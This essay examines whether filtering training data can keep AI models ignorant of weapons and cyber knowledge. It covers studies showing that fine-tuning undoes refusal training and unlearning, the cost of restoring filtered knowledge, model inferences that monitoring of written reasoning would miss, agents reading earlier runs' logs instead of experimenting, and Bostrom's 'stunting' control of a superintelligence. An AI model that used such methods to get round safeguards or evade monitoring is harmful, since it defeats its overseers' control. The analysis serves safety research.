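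In autumn 2026, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for more than a month, with little sign of the disaster that some people had predicted. Then "Black October" brought a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the claim, but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

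The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview was unnecessary, because defenders had by then spent nearly five months repairing flaws, as Anthropic had hoped. Nobody knows what releasing the model in April would have done, since nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have used before they were repaired.

The case for a few months' delay is strongest where repairs are permanent. Once users have installed a fix, an attacker gains nothing from that flaw, however good the next model is. But attackers can also learn from the fixes, because open-source projects often publish the code for a fix some days before most users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released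 between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each, with the fastest taking 12 hours.

Preparing the experiments cost far more, and the total spent on Firefox exceeded $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Even so, both browsers now receive weekly updates, and an attacker who needs only a day or two can act before the next one arrives.

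For such flaws, shortening *R* is easier than lengthening *L*. Anthropic could do little to slow Z.ai down, but Mozilla can keep a fix private until it is ready to send to users, as Ament and colleagues recommend. Somebody else might find the flaw during those few days, but they would have to find it without the fix to guide them.

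## Keeping an AI system ignorant of dangerous knowledge

Developers cannot control who uses a model once they have published its weights, but they can choose its training text beforehand. Data filtering keeps useful information about making weapons out of that text. If it succeeds, people who download the model should find none in it. The model could still acquire the missing knowledge if somebody supplied it or if the model worked it out.

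### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on much less text to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so users can often get it with a cleverly worded request. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (continue its training) until it stops refusing.

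Telling a model to behave as if it were ignorant works no better. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on models with historical knowledge limits, reports, citing earlier research, that instructing a modern model to act as though its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after pretraining. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text and preserves its activity on harmless text. But a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the parameters, usually bring the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from such failures that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

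Filtering should leave no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, so an attacker needs suitable teaching material as well as computing power.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without weapons-related biology, using 550 billion tokens for each.

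Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 relevant biology documents. Documents with two or more of these terms go to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates from the whole text whether the document is dangerous. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which contained more specialised material. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of the documents the blocklist had flagged there, which suggests that a keyword filter removes a good deal of harmless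 biology.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so the test is only a proxy for dangerous ability. A model can also beat chance without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, while random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and in that format the filtered models scored at about chance. They observed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

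They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to quickly weaken circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of biology.

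However, the filtered models could use the knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool may not need the model to read it. This reply is fair for a single fact but weaker for a long project, where a model might help by combining hundreds of passages and picking out the few that matter. That work took the Nth Country physicists much of their time. A model's ability to use material it wasn't trained on could also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without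 the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only when a vetted scientist is using it.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other studies, models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because an insult requires no particular fact, while technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They also trained models on false biology, but this gave no clear advantage over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

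### What happens as models grow

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak compared with leading systems. If larger models could learn a subject from fewer stray passages, filters would become less effective as models grew. Models can learn from such passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from occasional French phrases in training documents otherwise written in English.

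Yet they found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real weapons ability, so they filtered out medical text as a stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, such as a sentence about vaccines in an article on farming.

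A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a model trained without medical documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The best model size grows roughly with the square root of training computation, so these results correspond to unfiltered models with about 21 million and 330 million parameters. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

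Filtered models still improve on the missing subject as they grow, but much more slowly than unfiltered ones. So even if the gap widens with size, a very large filtered model could perform at least as well on that subject as a small unfiltered model that is already dangerous.

Developers may also worry that a model which knows nothing about a dangerous subject will not recognise questions about it. After the same refusal training, models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, and refused ordinary questions hardly any more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar without understanding it. Models trained with document filtering did much worse than those trained without medical tokens, and refused many ordinary questions too.

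The two studies differ on how durable document filtering is. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering. The studies removed knowledge of different subjects and compared filtering with different unlearning methods, so neither figure can serve as a general rule.

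### The price of putting it back

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and several have left viral data out of training as a precaution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well this filtering works in models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

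They too found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. They scored predictions about mutations by their correlation with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231). The effect varied a lot among viruses, however, and in the largest model a single family accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences.

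Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, restoring the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15, and the 150-million-parameter model about $1.

If the cost rose in proportion to model size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest tested would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost rose faster than size, and extending that trend gives about $10,000 to $70,000. These are crude extrapolations from a few small models, but even the highest figure would not deter a state or a large company.

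Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the computing for one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks would cost less than $100. The attack's 10,000 steps take about ten hours on one advanced chip. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data, and Maiwald and colleagues add that some actors may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

An attacker could spend far more on data than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 making its datasets and tests, and they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect good material. Real weapons knowledge may be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy for it. But most of the relevant viral protein sequences are in public databases. Filtering should therefore stay effective longest when it removes knowledge that few people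 have and nobody has collected in one place.

A state with its own weapons scientists could write the missing material itself, and would gain little from a model that only repeated what they knew. Filtering is a greater obstacle to an amateur who has neither the documents nor the expertise to choose them. But that amateur can wait for someone else to restore the missing knowledge to an open-weight model and upload the result. One person doing this can be enough to undo everyone else's restraint, as when one person publishes a secret.

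Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to dangerous data or to the models themselves. Their results give some support for controlling data. When they removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so the remaining families did not easily make up for the missing ones.

A filtered model sometimes regained part of the missing ability without seeing any of the missing data. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

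### Inferring what the data leaves out

A developer who deletes every document that states a dangerous fact may still leave indirect evidence of it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, June 2024) tested whether language models could recover a fact from such evidence.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction from an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", to well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the unnamed city, but its distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate it. The model was then asked to name the city without any of the statements in its prompt. It gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average, and could often pick out a food eaten there.

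In other experiments, models worked out whether a coin was biased from the results of individual flips, or wrote down a mathematical rule after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. The models made these inferences without writing out any reasoning, so monitoring their written reasoning would not have revealed them.

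They were also unreliable, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to do the same with dangerous knowledge. The experiment was easier because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of clues, about 5,000 for each city, and the answer was a place the model already knew well. Clues to a missing weapons fact would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents, and the model would have to construct an answer it had never seen.

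Later experiments found more inferences of this kind, but still mostly about things already covered in the model's training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on descriptions of fictional chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced particular outputs. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, and even GPT-4o did not show it for every behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another experiment, in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act more generally as if it were living in that century.

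A harder test is to withhold several decades of knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. After seeing a few example computer programs, the model can sometimes write a new one, but its correct answers are all single lines or small changes to the examples. Models trained on old text improve slowly at this as they get larger.

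Their model also shows how hard filtering is. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930, yet the model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Such details can get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books, among other ways. Deciding whether a text was written before 1931 should be easier than deciding whether it would help someone make a weapon, so a filter for dangerous knowledge would probably let some through as well.

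Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind and mentions a first attempt, the Machina Mirabilis project. Success would be impressive science but bad news for data filtering, because it would mean that a model could reconstruct a major theory that its developers had carefully removed from its training data.

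Newer AI agents can also run experiments and reason about the results at length. In *Unsatz* (2026), nine models investigated 80 simulated worlds with hidden laws, choosing which experiments to pay for. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the others each solved between 17 and 24.

In 268 of the 490 failures, the agent had collected enough data to fit the correct law but hadn't thought of the right form for the equations. More than half of the failures therefore came from poor reasoning rather than too little data, which suggests that better models will infer more from the same evidence. But these agents could request experiments to test their ideas, which a model with only filtered text to work from cannot do.

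In similar tests, ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, found that agents sometimes tried to read logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules through new experiments. A filtered model with an internet connection could likewise look up information that was removed from its training data, if that information is online.

### A superintelligence with very little information

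In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how people might control an AI far more capable than themselves. He called one of his proposals stunting, which meant limiting the AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. For example, its makers might keep it off the internet and give it only the data it needed for a particular task.

Bostrom doubted that keeping an AI ignorant would work reliably. An AI with too little information would not be very useful, and one that reasoned well enough might still infer a great deal from what it had. It could learn about its makers from its own code and hardware, which reflect their choices and the physical world they live in.

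The best-known illustration of such inference is *That Alien Message*, a short story that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in May 2008. In it, people on an Earth full of geniuses notice that the stars are changing brightness in a pattern. They treat the pattern as a message and work out a surprising amount about its senders' universe from very little data. The people stand for an AI, and the slow-thinking senders for its makers.

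Yudkowsky also makes the point directly, in a passage that *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* quotes and examines. He writes that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though he allows that it might still think Newton's older theory more likely.

Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it are different things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. If *E* is Einstein's theory, *N* is Newton's and *D* is the data, then

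P(*E* | *D*) / P(*N* | *D*) = [P(*E*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*D* | *E*) / P(*D* | *N*)].

The left side gives the odds between the theories after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the second compares how well each theory predicted the data. For an apple falling near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. No webcam can measure such a difference, so the second ratio is almost exactly one and the odds stay almost the same. Thinking longer about the same three frames would not change that. The reasoner would need other evidence, such as precise observations of Mercury's orbit.

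In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) makes a related objection to Bostrom. He uses a Bayesian model to argue that there are important limits on how much an AI can improve its predictions by modifying itself. An AI that reasons better can learn more from the evidence it has, but it still lacks observations that nobody has made.

Einstein's work seems at first to support Yudkowsky. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that Newtonian physics was not in any decisive experimental crisis when Einstein began. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the argument, Einstein's crucial step came from imagining what a person in a falling lift would experience, not from compressing data. Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for inventing explanations in this way. If he is right, that is a reason to expect data filtering to hold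 for today's models, but perhaps not for a different kind of system that could make such leaps.

However, Einstein had far more to work from than three frames of an apple, including two centuries of astronomy, a well-tested theory of electromagnetism, and precise measurements showing that objects of different materials fall at the same rate. He needed few new observations because other people had already made so many. Unlike an AI given only a few images, one trained on most of the world's science is in a similar position, even after its developers have removed the most dangerous documents.

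Even an AI that knew all the published science would lack some facts that have to be measured. The designers of Castle Bravo were among the best weapons physicists in the world, but they were wrong about how the lithium in their bomb would behave. A better reasoner might have noticed the questionable assumption, but would probably still have needed an experiment to be sure. Biology has many more such facts, because an organism's behaviour depends on a huge number of interacting parts. An AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well, or persuade people to run them, but someone or something would still have to do the laboratory work, including the parts that depend on tacit knowledge.

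Mathematics is the main exception. The definition of a cipher contains everything needed to find a flaw in it, and researchers can often test a proposed attack on a computer, without a laboratory. As far as anyone has disclosed, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 had not previously been published, so the training data contained no description of them to filter out. To keep a model from finding such flaws, a developer would have to remove much of the mathematics and programming that make it useful.

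People would find it similarly hard to keep a superintelligence ignorant of the physical world while using it. If they asked it to design a medicine, they would have to tell it a good deal about chemistry and biology. When a design failed, they would need to explain what had gone wrong, which would give the AI the result of an experiment it could not have run on its own.
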